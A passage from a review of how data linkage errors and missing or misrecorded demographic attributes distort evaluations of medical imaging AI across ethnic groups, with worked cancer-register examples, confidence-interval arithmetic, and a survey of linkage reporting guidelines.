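The new method describes each forename by 13 features, such as its length, its share of vowels and how common it is, and condenses them into eight numbers, called an embedding. Two forenames count as similar if their numbers are close, even if their spelling differs. This recovers many matches that errors in names would otherwise prevent, but it also joins different people whose names have a similar structure. The overall false match rate rose from 0.55% to 4.28%, and the extra false matches mostly affected the groups the method was meant to help. In *Mitigating Ethnoracial-Based Linkage Bias with Feature and Frequency-Aware Methods*, a conference abstract on the same work, Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues (2026) call this nearly eightfold increase modest.

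Giving more weight to matches on rare names also narrowed the gap in missed voters between Hispanic and White voters, from 60 to 36 points. But this was partly because it missed more White voters, 15% instead of 3%.

The 75% figure does not estimate how often real linkages miss Indigenous patients, because Lam and colleagues describe their allocation of errors as illustrative. They gave the small group of Indigenous or Pacific Islander voters almost as many errors as the much larger group of White voters. This damaged more than two-thirds of the surnames in the first group and about 1% in the second. In the real register, only 0.67% of surnames changed from one year to the next. The linkage also relied mainly on names, and a system with a full date of birth or a national number should do better.

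### Effects on research findings

Linkage errors can change a study's results as well as its size. *The Impact of Data Linkage Errors on Health and Social Research* (Monchka, Gedara and colleagues, 2026) found 13 publications that had measured this. Eleven reported a considerable effect, five of them on hazard ratios, which compare how quickly something happens in two groups. The sample is small, and researchers who find a large effect may be more likely to publish it.

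False matches tend to weaken a real association, because they attach one person's outcome to another person's characteristics. Missed matches make estimates less precise and can leave the sample unrepresentative. These errors can change results substantially. Randall and colleagues describe a study in which men with HIV seemed to go into hospital at about half the rate of other men (a ratio of 0.46), until better linkage gave a ratio of 1.45.

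The choice of linked datasets can also change the measured gap between ethnic groups. Petrović-van der Deen, Gibb and colleagues (2024), in *Linkage error and ethnicity information source affect estimates of ethnic disparities*, calculated disease rates in New Zealand from several combinations of linked datasets. Each additional link loses some people, because not everyone's records can be joined. Depending on the population and source of ethnicity used, lung cancer was 2.88 to 3.21 times as common in Māori as in Europeans, and cardiovascular disease was 1.70 to 1.87 times as common. Population loss and the source of ethnicity each affected the estimates separately. Every version showed a large gap, but a researcher comparing two studies that used different methods could mistake the effect of method for a change over time.

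In other studies, unequal linkage made little difference. *Impact of matching error on linked mortality outcome in a data linkage* examined 265,300 records of mental health patients in London, of which 93.7% matched national hospital and death records. Matched and unmatched patients differed, but correcting for this statistically barely changed the factors associated with death. *Validating linkage of multiple population-based administrative databases in Brazil* found that linkage more often missed mothers with less schooling or a mixed ethnic background. Among people with dengue, however, those it missed were similar to those it found.

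### Missed matches in a cancer register

Missed matches are especially harmful when the existence of a link is itself the information, as it often is in imaging datasets. Doidge and Harron (2019), in *Reflections on modern methods*, distinguish such links from those that only supply information. If a patient's family doctor record isn't matched, the analyst can see that data are missing, but if a cancer register entry isn't matched, the dataset shows a patient with cancer as healthy.

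Suppose a screening service has two groups of 10,000 women, with 100 cancers in each. It labels mammograms by linkage to a cancer register and treats women with no linked record as cancer-free. Linkage finds 98% of the cancers in group A and 80% in group B, with no false matches. For comparison, *Intensity and timing of physical activity in relation to postmenopausal breast cancer* estimates that linkage to US state registries found 90% of cases. Suppose also that a model flags 85% of the women with cancer and 10% of the others in both groups.

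| | Truth, in each group | Group A, as recorded | Group B, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 100 | 98 | 80 |
| Risk of cancer | 1.00% | 0.98% | 0.80% |
| Women with cancer whom the model flags | 85 | 83 | 68 |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Flagged women who have cancer | 7.9% | 7.7% | 6.3% |

The recorded risk is 2% too low in group A and 20% too low in group B. Measured sensitivity is still correct, because the missed links are unrelated to the images, so the 80 linked cancers are a fair sample of the 100. The other 20 women are counted as healthy, but they are too few to change the false positive rate much. An evaluator who looks only at sensitivity and specificity would find no sign of a problem.

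A model trained on these labels would learn the understated risk. Earlier experiments showed that models can often detect a patient's race in a mammogram. If this model can tell the groups apart, it will give a woman in group B with a true risk of 6% a risk of about 4.8%, and a woman in group A with the same true risk about 5.9%. A hospital that recalls women above 5% would recall only the woman in group A. If the model cannot tell the groups apart, it will understate the risk by about 11% for everyone. Checking calibration against the same register would not reveal either fault, because the test labels are wrong in the same way as the training labels.

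### False matches in the same register

Now suppose linkage finds all 100 cancers in a group but also joins 20 healthy women to other people's cancer records. The model flags 85 of the 100 women with cancer and 2 of the 20 healthy women, because it flags 10% of healthy women. It appears to find 87 of 120 cancers, a sensitivity of 72.5%. An evaluator would conclude that the model misses more than a quarter of cancers in this group, when it actually misses 15%. If the group includes 10,000 healthy women, 20 false matches is only 1 in 500 of them.

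Missed and false matches can also offset each other in the total. If linkage misses 20 of the 100 cancers and adds 20 false ones, the register total is still correct, but a fifth of the "cancer" labels are wrong and measured sensitivity falls to 70%. Comparing the total with national cancer rates would not detect these errors.

Doidge and Harron point out that a false match does harm only if it changes the information. If linkage joins a woman with cancer to another woman's cancer record, she still gets the right label, although the date and size of the tumour may be wrong.

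Missed matches within a hospital's own records can also cause data leakage, because one patient then appears as two. If linkage misses Black patients more often, as the English rules did, the leakage could make the model look better for them than it is.

### When illness, death or migration affects the links

In the cancer example, measured sensitivity was correct only because the missed links were unrelated to the images. In practice, whether linkage finds a woman may depend on how ill she is, and illness affects what her mammogram shows. Suppose again that the model finds 85 of 100 cancers, a true sensitivity of 85%, and that linkage misses 20 of the 100. If those 20 are advanced tumours, all of which the model finds, the evaluator will count 65 of the other 80 as found and report a sensitivity of 81%. If the 20 are small tumours and the model finds only 10 of them, the evaluator will count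 75 of the other 80 as found and report 94%.

Linkage to death records can fail more often for some groups of people. *Describing the linkages of the immigration, refugees and citizenship Canada permanent resident* reports that staff linked 96.2% of 1.9 million deaths in Ontario to health records, but were less likely to link people who died before the age of 45. If a dataset counts everyone without a linked death record as alive, it will overstate survival among young patients, and a model trained on it to predict survival from scans will overestimate their chances.

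A woman who moves abroad after her mammogram and is diagnosed with cancer there has no entry in her old country's register, so even perfect linkage would label her healthy. Randall and colleagues stress that an unlinked patient has not necessarily been missed. In one of the studies they cite, most patients with no match in US Medicare claims did not have Medicare. Better matching cannot help in such cases, so developers need to know when each patient left the area that the register covers and stop counting them as healthy from that date.

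### What imaging studies have measured

No published study seems to have followed unequal linkage error from a register into an imaging model and measured the effect on each group of patients, so applying the epidemiological findings to imaging AI is an inference. There is good evidence that linkage errors are often unequal, and the arithmetic above follows from its assumptions, but the size of the effect in real imaging datasets is unknown. The closest experiment, described earlier, deliberately corrupted breast density labels in one direction. It showed that such errors can harm a particular subgroup, but it did not show that linkage produces them.

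Few studies report on linkage for images. In one of them, *Feasibility of cross-vendor linkage of ophthalmic images with electronic health record data*, Mbagwu, Chu and colleagues (2024) linked eye scans from two US practices to a national eye disease registry. They failed to link 8,700 of the 54,896 patients, and could not describe those patients by race or ethnicity because the data are missing for all of them. The share of images linked rose from 67% for patients last scanned in 2014–15 to 95% for those last scanned in 2020–21, and the share of patients linked ranged from 76% to 91% across types of scan. A training set made up of the linked images would therefore contain fewer older scans. Some of the unlinked patients were not real people, since 2,365 had numbers in their names.

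Images can also be filed under the wrong patient within an archive. In *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval*, Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognise a person's eye from its pattern of blood vessels, and asked experts to review the photographs it flagged as suspicious. The experts confirmed a wrong identity in 0.59% of all test images from the Rotterdam Study, a Dutch population study, and 0.16% of those from AREDS, a US study of eye disease. In UK Biobank, 0.26% were wrong, all because someone had confused the left and right eyes. The true rates may be higher, because the experts saw only the flagged images. For X-rays, *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* cites a study at one hospital that found 0.075% of cases misfiled. None of these figures are broken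 down by ethnicity.

Missing labels can make a model look better than it is, as in the example of the small tumours. *A quantitative analysis of the improvement provided by comprehensive annotation* examined a public set of CT scans in which annotators had marked only some of the abnormalities. Testing on the incomplete labels tended to overestimate the AI's performance. Linkage did not cause these omissions, but a register that lacks some cancers leaves the same kind of gap.

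### Corrections and what they cost

Excluding unlinked patients is the simplest correction, but it works only if every patient should have a link. In the cancer example, it would remove almost all the healthy women. The service could instead exclude women whose names, dates of birth or identity numbers are incomplete, because it cannot trust a missing link for them. Suppose this removes 5% of group A and 40% of group B. The labels improve, but the model now trains on 9,500 women from group A and 6,000 from group B. If sicker women more often have incomplete records, the women who remain are also healthier than average. *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* (2025) compares this risk to survey non-response.

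Weighting gives some linked patients extra weight to stand in for the missed ones. If linkage finds 80 of the 100 cancers in group B, each linked cancer counts as 1.25, which brings the recorded risk back to about 1%. The developer has to know that linkage finds 80% of the cancers and assume that the missed cancers look like the linked ones. The 20 missed cancers also remain in the training data as healthy images. Large weights also make the results unstable. If linkage misses 75% of a group, each person it finds counts as four, so a few unusual patients can change the result.

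In a sensitivity analysis, the evaluator recalculates the results under several plausible error rates. Suppose linkage misses 20 cancers in group B, and nobody knows whether the model flagged those women. The model flagged 68 of the 80 known cancers, so its true sensitivity is between 68%, if it missed all 20, and 88%, if it found them all. In group A, where only two cancers are missing, the range is 83% to 85%. The model could be equally good for both groups or much worse for group B, and the labels are not enough to tell which. This analysis takes the fewest resources of the three corrections and requires no assumption about which patients were missed, but it does not correct the training labels.

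All three depend on knowing the error rate in each group. Robach and colleagues consider false links more feasible to estimate than missed ones. In their work on cohort studies, Harron and colleagues explain that linkers and analysts often work separately, so the methods available depend on how closely they cooperate.

Linkers could also pass on their uncertainty. *Evaluating bias due to data linkage error in electronic healthcare records* (Harron, Wade and colleagues, 2014) compared two ways of linking hospital admissions to laboratory infection records. One accepted the best-scoring candidate above a threshold, and the other used the probability that each candidate was the right match. If linkers released match probabilities, an imaging dataset could record a 70% chance that a woman is in the cancer register, instead of a yes or a no.

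Better linkage would reduce the need for corrections. Randall and colleagues tried a separate match threshold for each group, but linkage quality barely changed. More complete identifiers are likely to help more, since records with missing values were harder to link in several of these studies. The effort put into linkage should also depend on how the data will be used. DARE UK's *NHS England Engagement Series* notes that an error rate that matters little for population trends may matter a great deal when the linked data are used in a system that makes predictions about individuals.

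Developers can use the images themselves to check for wrong-patient errors. The retinal software of Vargas Quiros and colleagues missed 0.4 to 9.3 of every 1,000 misfiled photographs, depending on the dataset, at a setting that raised five false alarms per 1,000 correctly filed ones. It needs at least one other image of the same eye and is less reliable on poor photographs. In UK Biobank, at a threshold fixed in advance, it raised 35 false alarms per 1,000 among the lower-quality half of the images and none among the other half. Because the software could also be used to identify people in anonymous datasets, the team releases it only to verified users under a licence.

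## Age, sex and ethnicity: recorded, missing or inferred

An evaluator can compare a model's results for men and women, or for different ethnic groups, only if the test set includes each patient's sex or ethnicity. Without those attributes, the evaluator has only an overall result, which can hide a large difference between groups.

Suppose a test set includes 1,000 patients with a disease, 470 of them women, and a model finds 840 of the 1,000, an overall sensitivity of 84%. If all 160 missed patients were women, the model found only 310 of the 470, a sensitivity of 66%. If 140 of the patients were Asian, it could have missed all of them. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) make this calculation in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, with percentages from published tests of marketed products. Gaps this extreme are unlikely, but the overall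 figure does not rule them out.

### Where attributes come from

Attributes get into a dataset in four ways:

- Self-report: the patient chooses the answer, for example on a registration form.
- Staff entry: a receptionist, doctor or researcher decides.
- Linkage: the dataset's makers copy the attribute from another record of the same person.
- Inference: an algorithm estimates it from the image, or from the patient's name and address.

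Similar datasets can differ in how age, sex and ethnicity were recorded. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that patients reported their own sex in MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14, whereas clinicians assigned it in CheXpert. Age in MIMIC-CXR is the patient's age at first admission, so someone first admitted at 52 and X-rayed at 58 is recorded as 52. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, a test of chest X-ray software, reports "investigator-observed" ethnicity, which means that the researchers judged it themselves.

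Linkage copies an attribute without correcting mistakes made by the patient or the receptionist, and it leaves gaps. MIMIC-CXR does not include age or sex, so *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) obtained them by linking its patients to MIMIC-IV. This gave sex and age for 94.6% of 60,547 patients, but race or ethnicity for only 79.0%. When Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used the data, race was missing for about 100,000 X-rays of patients who had gone only to the emergency department. Those patients were probably less ill than admitted patients, so a comparison between racial groups leaves out many milder cases.

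*Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports demographic details for 155,064 of the 282,693 New York-area patients whose brain scans were used to train its model. The newest scans lacked these details because the hospital had updated its patient records and image archive at different times. About a third of the patients with details were in an ethnicity group labelled excluded, other, unknown or refused.

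Recorded attributes can also be wrong. Lotfinia and colleagues found a patient aged 238 in a Vietnamese chest X-ray dataset. That error is easy to spot, but a wrong ethnicity is hard to detect from the entry alone.

### How accurate the records are

Researchers can check recorded ethnicity by linking health records to a census, in which people or their households give the answer. Razieh, Powell and colleagues (2025) did this for England in *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources*, comparing the 2021 census with four sources: family doctor records, hospital records, the two combined, and records of a talking-therapy service. Three of the four covered more than 43 million people each. The table shows how many people in each ethnic group in the health records were recorded in the same group in the census.

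| Group in the health record | Same group in the census |
|---|---|
| White British | 96% or more in every source |
| Bangladeshi | 93% or more |
| Pakistani | 87% or more |
| Indian | 83% or more |
| Chinese | 80% or more |
| Black African, Black Caribbean | 70% to 86% |
| Mixed groups | 75% or less |
| Other Black | 19% or less |
| Gypsy or Irish Traveller | 6% or less |

These figures leave out people with no stated ethnicity. In hospital records, which are most likely to accompany a scan, the latest entry was "not stated" or "not known" for 22% of people, compared with under 3% in family doctor records. The hospital system has no category for Arab or Traveller patients. Razieh and colleagues cite reports that staff sometimes fill in ethnicity without asking the patient, but the records do not show which entries were made this way.

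*Quality of ethnicity data within Scottish health records and implications of misclassification* (Amele, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) starts from the census. It covers 3.8 million people and shows what the health service's best ethnicity file held for each ethnic group.

| Group in the 2011 census | Same group in health records | Different group | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Scottish | 65% | 5% | 30% |
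| White Other British | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| Pakistani | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| Bangladeshi | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Caribbean or Black | 26% | 50% | 24% |
| White Gypsy/Traveller | 4% | 69% | 27% |

Pakistani patients had the most complete records but were listed under the wrong group more often than White Scottish patients. A developer who checks only for blanks would miss these errors. Such errors also changed the estimated risk of severe COVID-19. White Gypsy/Traveller people were 1.68 times as likely as White Scottish people to have severe COVID-19 when ethnicity came from the census, and 0.73 times as likely when it came from health records. However, so few people were correctly listed that the true value of the second ratio could be anywhere from 0.10 to 5.15.

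In the United States, Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) linked the primary care records of 5.86 million patients to Census Bureau data in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*. Race or ethnicity was missing from the health records of 19.3% of patients. The share was 17.7% for White patients, 35.2% for Asian patients, and 39.1% for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, so the data was missing more often for the minority groups, unlike in Scotland. Where both sources had an entry, they disagreed in 8.0% of cases.

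Almost all multiracial patients fell into that 8%. Of the people listed as multiracial in either source, only 0.5% were listed that way in both. Most of the others came from large practices whose records listed no multiracial patients, which suggests that the practices' forms allowed only one answer. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) criticises heart ultrasound datasets for the same restriction.

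Ouyang and colleagues do not treat the census as correct. When they compared people's answers to the 2020 census and to another Census Bureau survey from about the same time, 5.1% differed. Some of these differences are errors, and others arise because people describe themselves differently on different occasions. The English and Scottish studies use the census as a gold standard, so they probably overstate the errors in health records a little, but a disagreement rate of about 5% cannot explain half of a group being in the wrong category.

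### How wrong attributes hide a gap

Suppose a model finds the cancer in 85% of 2,000 cancer patients from a large group and 65% of 200 from a small group. Clerks have recorded half of the small group's patients as members of the large group, and 5% of the large group's patients as members of the small one. The 200 patients recorded in the small group are then 100 real members, of whom the model finds 65, and 100 members of the large group, of whom it finds 85. Measured sensitivity is therefore 150 of 200, or 75%, for the recorded small group and 84% for the recorded large group. The recording errors alone have reduced the measured gap from 20 points to 9.

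The 5% error rate in the large group shrank the gap most, because it moved 100 of that group's 2,000 people into a group of only 200. Those errors alone would have cut the gap to about 13 points, whereas the small group's errors alone would have left it at about 19. The Scottish records would shrink a gap further, because only 35% of the people listed there as Caribbean or Black had given that answer in the census.

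This arithmetic assumes that the clerks' mistakes are unrelated to how hard a patient's cancer is to see. If they are related, the measured gap could grow or shrink.

### How often datasets and products report attributes

Many imaging datasets omit patients' demographic attributes. The RSNA article cites a review of 23 public chest X-ray datasets, of which only 17% reported race or ethnicity. According to AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*, a 2026 review of 203 public datasets found that a third did not include patients' ages. In the others, children were 6,026 of 512,608 patients, or just over 1%. The reviewers also trained models to detect an enlarged heart in adults and tested them on healthy children. False alarms were most common in children under two and fell steadily with age. Developers cannot check for this pattern in a dataset that lacks ages.

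Eye-imaging datasets also provide age and sex more often than ethnicity. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined 192 datasets used to evaluate approved eye-imaging products. Age was available for 52%, sex for 51% and ethnicity for 21%. Of the 74 studies covered in *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies*, 21 reported patients' race, and only 10 of those explained how it was assessed.

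In the broadest count for commercial products, Walston and colleagues found 545 peer-reviewed studies, published from 2010 onwards, that tested 252 radiology products on patients. Of these studies, 392 (72%) described the patients by sex, age group or race, but only 77 (14%) also gave results for the subgroups they described.

- Sex: 366 of the 453 studies that could include both sexes gave the numbers of each, and 59 of those gave results by sex.
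- Age: 79 studies gave the number of patients in at least two age groups, and 40 of those gave results for the same groups. Another 27 gave results by age without the number of patients behind them.
- Race or ethnicity: 45 studies gave the mix, and 8 of those gave results by group.

Chest X-ray studies reported results for at least one subgroup most often (30%), while studies of PET scans and of the urinary system never did. The most tested product, Lunit's Insight CXR, had 34 studies, 16 of them with subgroup results, but 135 products had only one study each.

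Reporting of subgroup results has not clearly improved. The odds that a study gave them rose by about 4% per publication year, but the margin of error runs from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. Manufacturer-funded studies were no more or less likely to give them, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out half or almost double the odds. One author did the searching and selection, so the exact counts may be off, but the gap between 72% and 14% is too large for that to matter.

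*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covers software approved in Japan, found no performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity in the regulatory records of any product.

### Why 20 ill patients settle little

Even when a study reports results for a subgroup, the subgroup may have too few patients for the results to mean much. Suppose a subgroup has 20 patients with the disease and the model finds 17, a sensitivity of 85%. The simplest 95% confidence interval would run from 69% to an impossible 101%. The Wilson interval never exceeds 100%. It contains every true sensitivity p that differs from the measured one by no more than 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of patients with the disease.

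For 17 out of 20 (85%), the lowest true sensitivity consistent with the result is 64%. If the true sensitivity were 64%, results within about 21 points of it would be unremarkable, and 85% is just at the edge of that range.

| Ill patients in the subgroup | Found by the model | Sensitivity | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| 200 | 170 | 85% | 79% to 89% |
| 2,000 | 1,700 | 85% | 83% to 86% |

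If the model finds 13 of 20 ill patients in a second subgroup, its sensitivity there is 65%, with an interval from 43% to 82%. The measured gap is 20 points, but the two intervals overlap so much that the model could be equally good for both subgroups, or far worse for the second than measured. In a screening service where 1% of people have the disease, finding even 20 ill patients in that subgroup requires screening about 2,000 of its members.

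Walston and colleagues worked out how many patients a study needs to compare men and women. They call their method a Wilson interval, but their supplement uses the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities being compared, and p is their average. For sensitivities of 95% and 85%, n is about 140 ill patients of each sex, which gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the gap. To detect a gap half as wide, between 92.5% and 87.5%, the study would need about 560 of each sex.

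They applied the formula to tuberculosis, because the World Health Organization sets a target sensitivity for it and studies usually state how many patients had the disease. At 10% prevalence, including 140 patients of each sex with tuberculosis requires about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. One study with that prevalence had 1,232 patients in total. Of the 21 datasets they could assess, 14 (67%) were probably too small for a comparison by sex. Whether a dataset was large enough depended on prevalence as well as total size. A dataset of 5,887 people was too small because only 0.3%, about 18 people, had tuberculosis, while one of 2,812 people was large enough because 30% had it.

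Sex is the easiest attribute to audit because it splits patients roughly in half. Age bands and ethnic groups are smaller, and combinations such as Black women over 80 are smaller still. An audit that finds no gap is therefore hard to interpret. *KAISEN* (2026) lists three situations that produce this same result: there is no gap, the audit looked at the wrong attributes, or the subgroup was too small for a gap to be detected.

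### Privacy rules remove what the check needs

The RSNA article suggests that every dataset should include at least age, sex or gender, race and ethnicity. The basic DICOM profile for removing patients' identities deletes age, sex and ethnic group unless the researchers choose to keep them. There are good reasons both to include these details and to delete them. Deleting them protects patients who could otherwise be recognised. If a dataset from a small town's hospital includes a 97-year-old Bangladeshi woman, her neighbours may work out who she is and learn about her health from the scan.

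Microsoft Research, which also counted public imaging datasets, suspects that some dataset makers leave out age because they consider it too risky to include. Other datasets lose attributes by accident. *Copycats* (2024) describes copies of medical datasets on sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face that are missing their metadata and sometimes their licence.

Rules on small numbers limit what evaluators can publish even when they have the attributes. Razieh and colleagues had to suppress every count below 10 and round the rest to the nearest 5. Amele and colleagues withheld some figures so that readers could not work out a small group's number by subtraction from the total. In a subgroup with 20 ill patients, a minimum count of 10 would prevent evaluators from publishing a result of "17 of 20", because it reveals that the model missed three people. At a sensitivity of 85%, a subgroup needs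 67 ill patients before the number missed reaches 10. The groups with the least reliable records are often the smallest, so the rule mainly affects them.

Hospital staff can still calculate a figure that is suppressed in publication. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, the Census Bureau joined the records on its own secure computers, removed names and addresses, and added small random errors to the counts before releasing them. The researchers saw only patient records identified by codes. A hospital could likewise test a model on full records and publish only the results that are safe to release. Outsiders would then have to trust the hospital, and they could not test a second model on the same patients.

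*Structuring Variability in Human Gait Datasets* recommends distinguishing attributes that nobody collected from those that the makers collected but did not release, or left out on purpose. The distinction matters because an evaluator can ask the hospital to run the comparison if the attributes still exist, but an access agreement cannot help if nobody collected them.

### Keeping attributes

The main argument for keeping demographic attributes in a dataset is that deleting them prevents researchers from checking a model for bias, while the images can still reveal the same information. Gichoya and colleagues showed that models can recognise a patient's race from the image alone, so a model trained on files without that field can still treat groups differently. Walston and colleagues recommend reporting attributes even where nobody expects them to matter, because a model may learn different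 biases from those of a human reader.

Patients have a right to decline to answer questions about their demographics, so Walston and colleagues think that demanding stricter collection would be impractical. They suggest also testing the model on a benchmark dataset with complete attributes for every patient. This would reveal some faults, but it cannot replace a local test, because models that showed no gaps between groups at one hospital have shown them at another.

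Many researchers drop patients with missing demographic data. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* excluded every image for which sex, age or, in the datasets that include it, race was missing. At the missing rates in the US primary care records, such exclusions would reduce 1,000 White patients to 823 and 1,000 Asian patients to 648. A balanced test set would become unbalanced, and the remaining Asian patients might not be typical of the original 1,000.

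### Aggregating groups

Merging small ethnic groups into larger ones protects privacy, narrows the margins of error and makes the records appear more accurate. In England, agreement between the ethnicity in the latest hospital entry and the census rose from 86.4% with 18 categories to 93.3% with five. Much of the disagreement was between similar categories, such as Black African and Other Black.

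Merging ethnic groups hides differences within the merged group. In research illustrated in the RSNA article, differences in underdiagnosis between detailed groups, such as Korean and Indian patients, were often larger than those between broad racial groups. According to *Ethnicity data resource in population-wide health records*, English health records include more than 250 self-identified ethnic groups, which most studies reduce to five or six. In Scotland, the 2,644 Gypsy/Traveller people make up less than 0.1% of the broad White category, so a model's performance on them would have almost no effect on the overall result for White patients.

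Broad ethnic categories also vary between countries and datasets. English health records put Chinese patients under "Other", the English census puts them under "Asian", and the US "Asian" group includes both Chinese and Indian patients. The X-ray study with investigator-observed ethnicity used the categories Chinese, Malay, Indian, and "White or multiracial". Sensitivity for "Asian" patients in one country is therefore not comparable with sensitivity in another unless the detailed groups are also available.

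### Inferring attributes

Missing attributes can be inferred without asking patients. *FairLLaVA* used existing software to predict sex, age and race from chest X-rays, and the predictions were accurate on two datasets not used for training. The RSNA article describes using such predictions to estimate the largest gap between groups that a model could have, even when the test set doesn't record patients' attributes.

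Software that predicts race accurately overall can still identify small groups poorly. Suppose 300 of 10,000 patients are Asian, about the share in MIMIC-CXR, and the software is right for 95% of Asian patients and 95% of the rest. It labels 285 Asian patients correctly, but it also labels 485 other people as Asian. Almost two-thirds of the "Asian" subgroup would then not be Asian, which would hide most of any gap between Asian patients and the rest. The software also learned from recorded race, which has all the faults described above.

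A common US method infers race from surname and address using census figures. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the usual surname tables still merge Asian people and Pacific Islanders. The method therefore cannot identify the group whose race was missing most often. It also needs names and addresses, which imaging datasets should not contain, so only the hospital could use it.

The appearance-based method of Masroor and colleagues uses no demographic groups in training, but they still needed patients' real attributes to show that it worked.

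### Race and biology

A more basic objection is that a gap between racial groups explains little because race is a poor proxy for biology. Researchers in this field largely accept the premise. *AI alignment in medical imaging*, a study of bias in chest X-ray models, treats self-reported race as a social, political and legal construct. People's answers can also change, and 7.2% of the 4.84 million Americans whom Ouyang and colleagues could follow across censuses had inconsistent answers. A developer who suspects a physical cause, such as breast density, should record it directly, because a woman's race is only a rough guide to it.

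Self-reported race helps answer a different question, whether the model fails some people more often because of how society and hospitals treat them. Doctors may diagnose a group late, or radiologists may write shorter reports about them, and neither would show up in measurements of the body. For this purpose, the patient's own answer is better than a clerk's guess or a prediction from the image, because only the patient was present at every appointment.

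## What guidelines for reporting data linkage ask of developers

A developer who downloads mammograms labelled from a cancer register cannot tell from the files whether linkage missed more cancers in one ethnic group than in another. The people who linked the data may know, or could find out. Reporting guidelines are agreed lists of what authors should disclose about a study or dataset, and are meant to pass on this kind of information. The main guidelines on data linkage come from epidemiology and drug safety research, but imaging developers can use most of their items unchanged.

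### Four guidelines, 2011 to 2020

Bohensky, Jolley and colleagues (2011), in *Development and validation of reporting guidelines for studies involving data linkage*, developed 14 reporting items through a literature review and a Delphi process, in which experts answer rounds of questions until they broadly agree. The experts were all Australian and included statisticians, registry administrators, clinicians and a journal editor. Six items cover data sources, four cover the variables researchers selected, three cover linkage technology and analysis, and one covers ethics, privacy and security. Ranchon, Chanoine and colleagues (2023) used the guidelines to assess French studies in *Development of Indirect Health Data Linkage on Health Product Use*. In their wording, authors should report how complete and accurate the linking variables are, look for bias among unlinked cases, and justify the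 denominator of any linkage rate.

Benchimol, Smeeth and colleagues (2015), in *The REporting of studies Conducted using Observational Routinely-collected health Data (RECORD) Statement*, extended STROBE, the main reporting guideline for observational studies, to research that reuses routine health data. More than 100 researchers, journal editors and users of research contributed, through two surveys and a working committee. Four of the 13 items in RECORD concern linkage:

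- Item 1.3: state in the title or abstract that the study linked databases.
- Item 6.3: consider a flow diagram showing how many people had linked data at each stage.
- Item 12.3: state whether the linkage joined people, institutions or something else, how it worked, and how the authors evaluated its quality.
- Item 13.1: describe how the authors selected the people in the study, including any whom they excluded for lack of a link.

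The explanatory text is more demanding than the items. It recommends disclosing who did the linkage, which details they used for blocking, the match threshold and any manual review, and comparing linked with unlinked people. If someone else linked the data earlier, a reference to their description is enough.

RECORD applies to researchers reporting a study, who often do not have this information. *GUILD* (GUidance for Information about Linking Data sets; Gilbert, Lafferty and colleagues, 2017) therefore also gives guidance to the organisations that supply and link the data. A core group of four drafted the guidance and revised it over three meetings with other British experts. A further 24 British experts then reviewed it, and the group discussed revisions with six experts from other countries. They used no formal method to reach consensus. The main disagreement was over disclosure controls,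 which protect privacy by coarsening or altering the data before analysts see them.

Gilbert and colleagues state that GUILD does not set minimum standards and is not a checklist or protocol. Developers therefore cannot pass or fail it, and two developers who follow it may report different information about their datasets.

Langan, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) added 15 items to RECORD for drug safety research in *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*. In *Data linkage in pharmacoepidemiology*, Pratt, Mack and colleagues (2020) thought that these items did not cover linkage well enough. Their working group, drawn from universities, industry, contract research and regulators, wrote a checklist with five parts: data sources, linkage variables, methods, results and evaluation. The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology endorsed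 it after inviting comments from members. A companion summary, *Guidelines for Data Linkage in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Pratt, Chun and colleagues), adds questions to settle before linking, such as whether the source data are complete enough and whether the link would add anything useful.

### Newer guidelines and possible successors

Two other documents overlap with these four. *CONSORT extension for the reporting of randomised controlled trials* (Kwakkenbos, Imran and colleagues, 2021), known as CONSORT-ROUTINE, has a linkage item almost identical to item 12.3 of RECORD. *Good Practice Data Linkage (GPD)*, which German research societies published in 2019 and in English in 2020, has 27 recommendations covering the whole linkage project, including data protection and ethics.

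The EQUATOR Network, which maintains the main register of health reporting guidelines, also lists those still in development. No title mentions data linkage in its lists from August and October 2026, *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs* and *Reporting guidelines under development for observational studies*. The AI and modelling group includes guidelines on AI in mental health and on foundation models in endoscopy, but none on linkage. EQUATOR also lists no successor in its entries for the Bohensky and Pratt guidelines. A team could be developing a linkage guideline without having registered it.

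The newest related document is a guideline on research with routine health data that The BMJ published in June 2026. It covers data quality, missing data and the validation of AI models, according to LMU Open Science Center's summary, *International Guideline for Routinely Collected Health Data* (2026). The summary does not include linkage among the key recommendations. General standards for AI datasets, such as STANDING Together, cover more than linkage. A developer who links images to a register in late 2026 therefore still has to rely mainly on guidance from 2011 to 2020.

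### GUILD step 1: data provision

GUILD is the most useful of the four for a dataset maker because its items follow the data from the organisation that collected them to the finished paper.

In item 1a, Gilbert and colleagues ask each data provider, such as a screening service or a cancer register, to describe the people in its dataset, the area it covers, the number of records and how it handled people who opted out. Readers can then identify patients who could never have been linked, such as women who live outside the area a cancer register covers.

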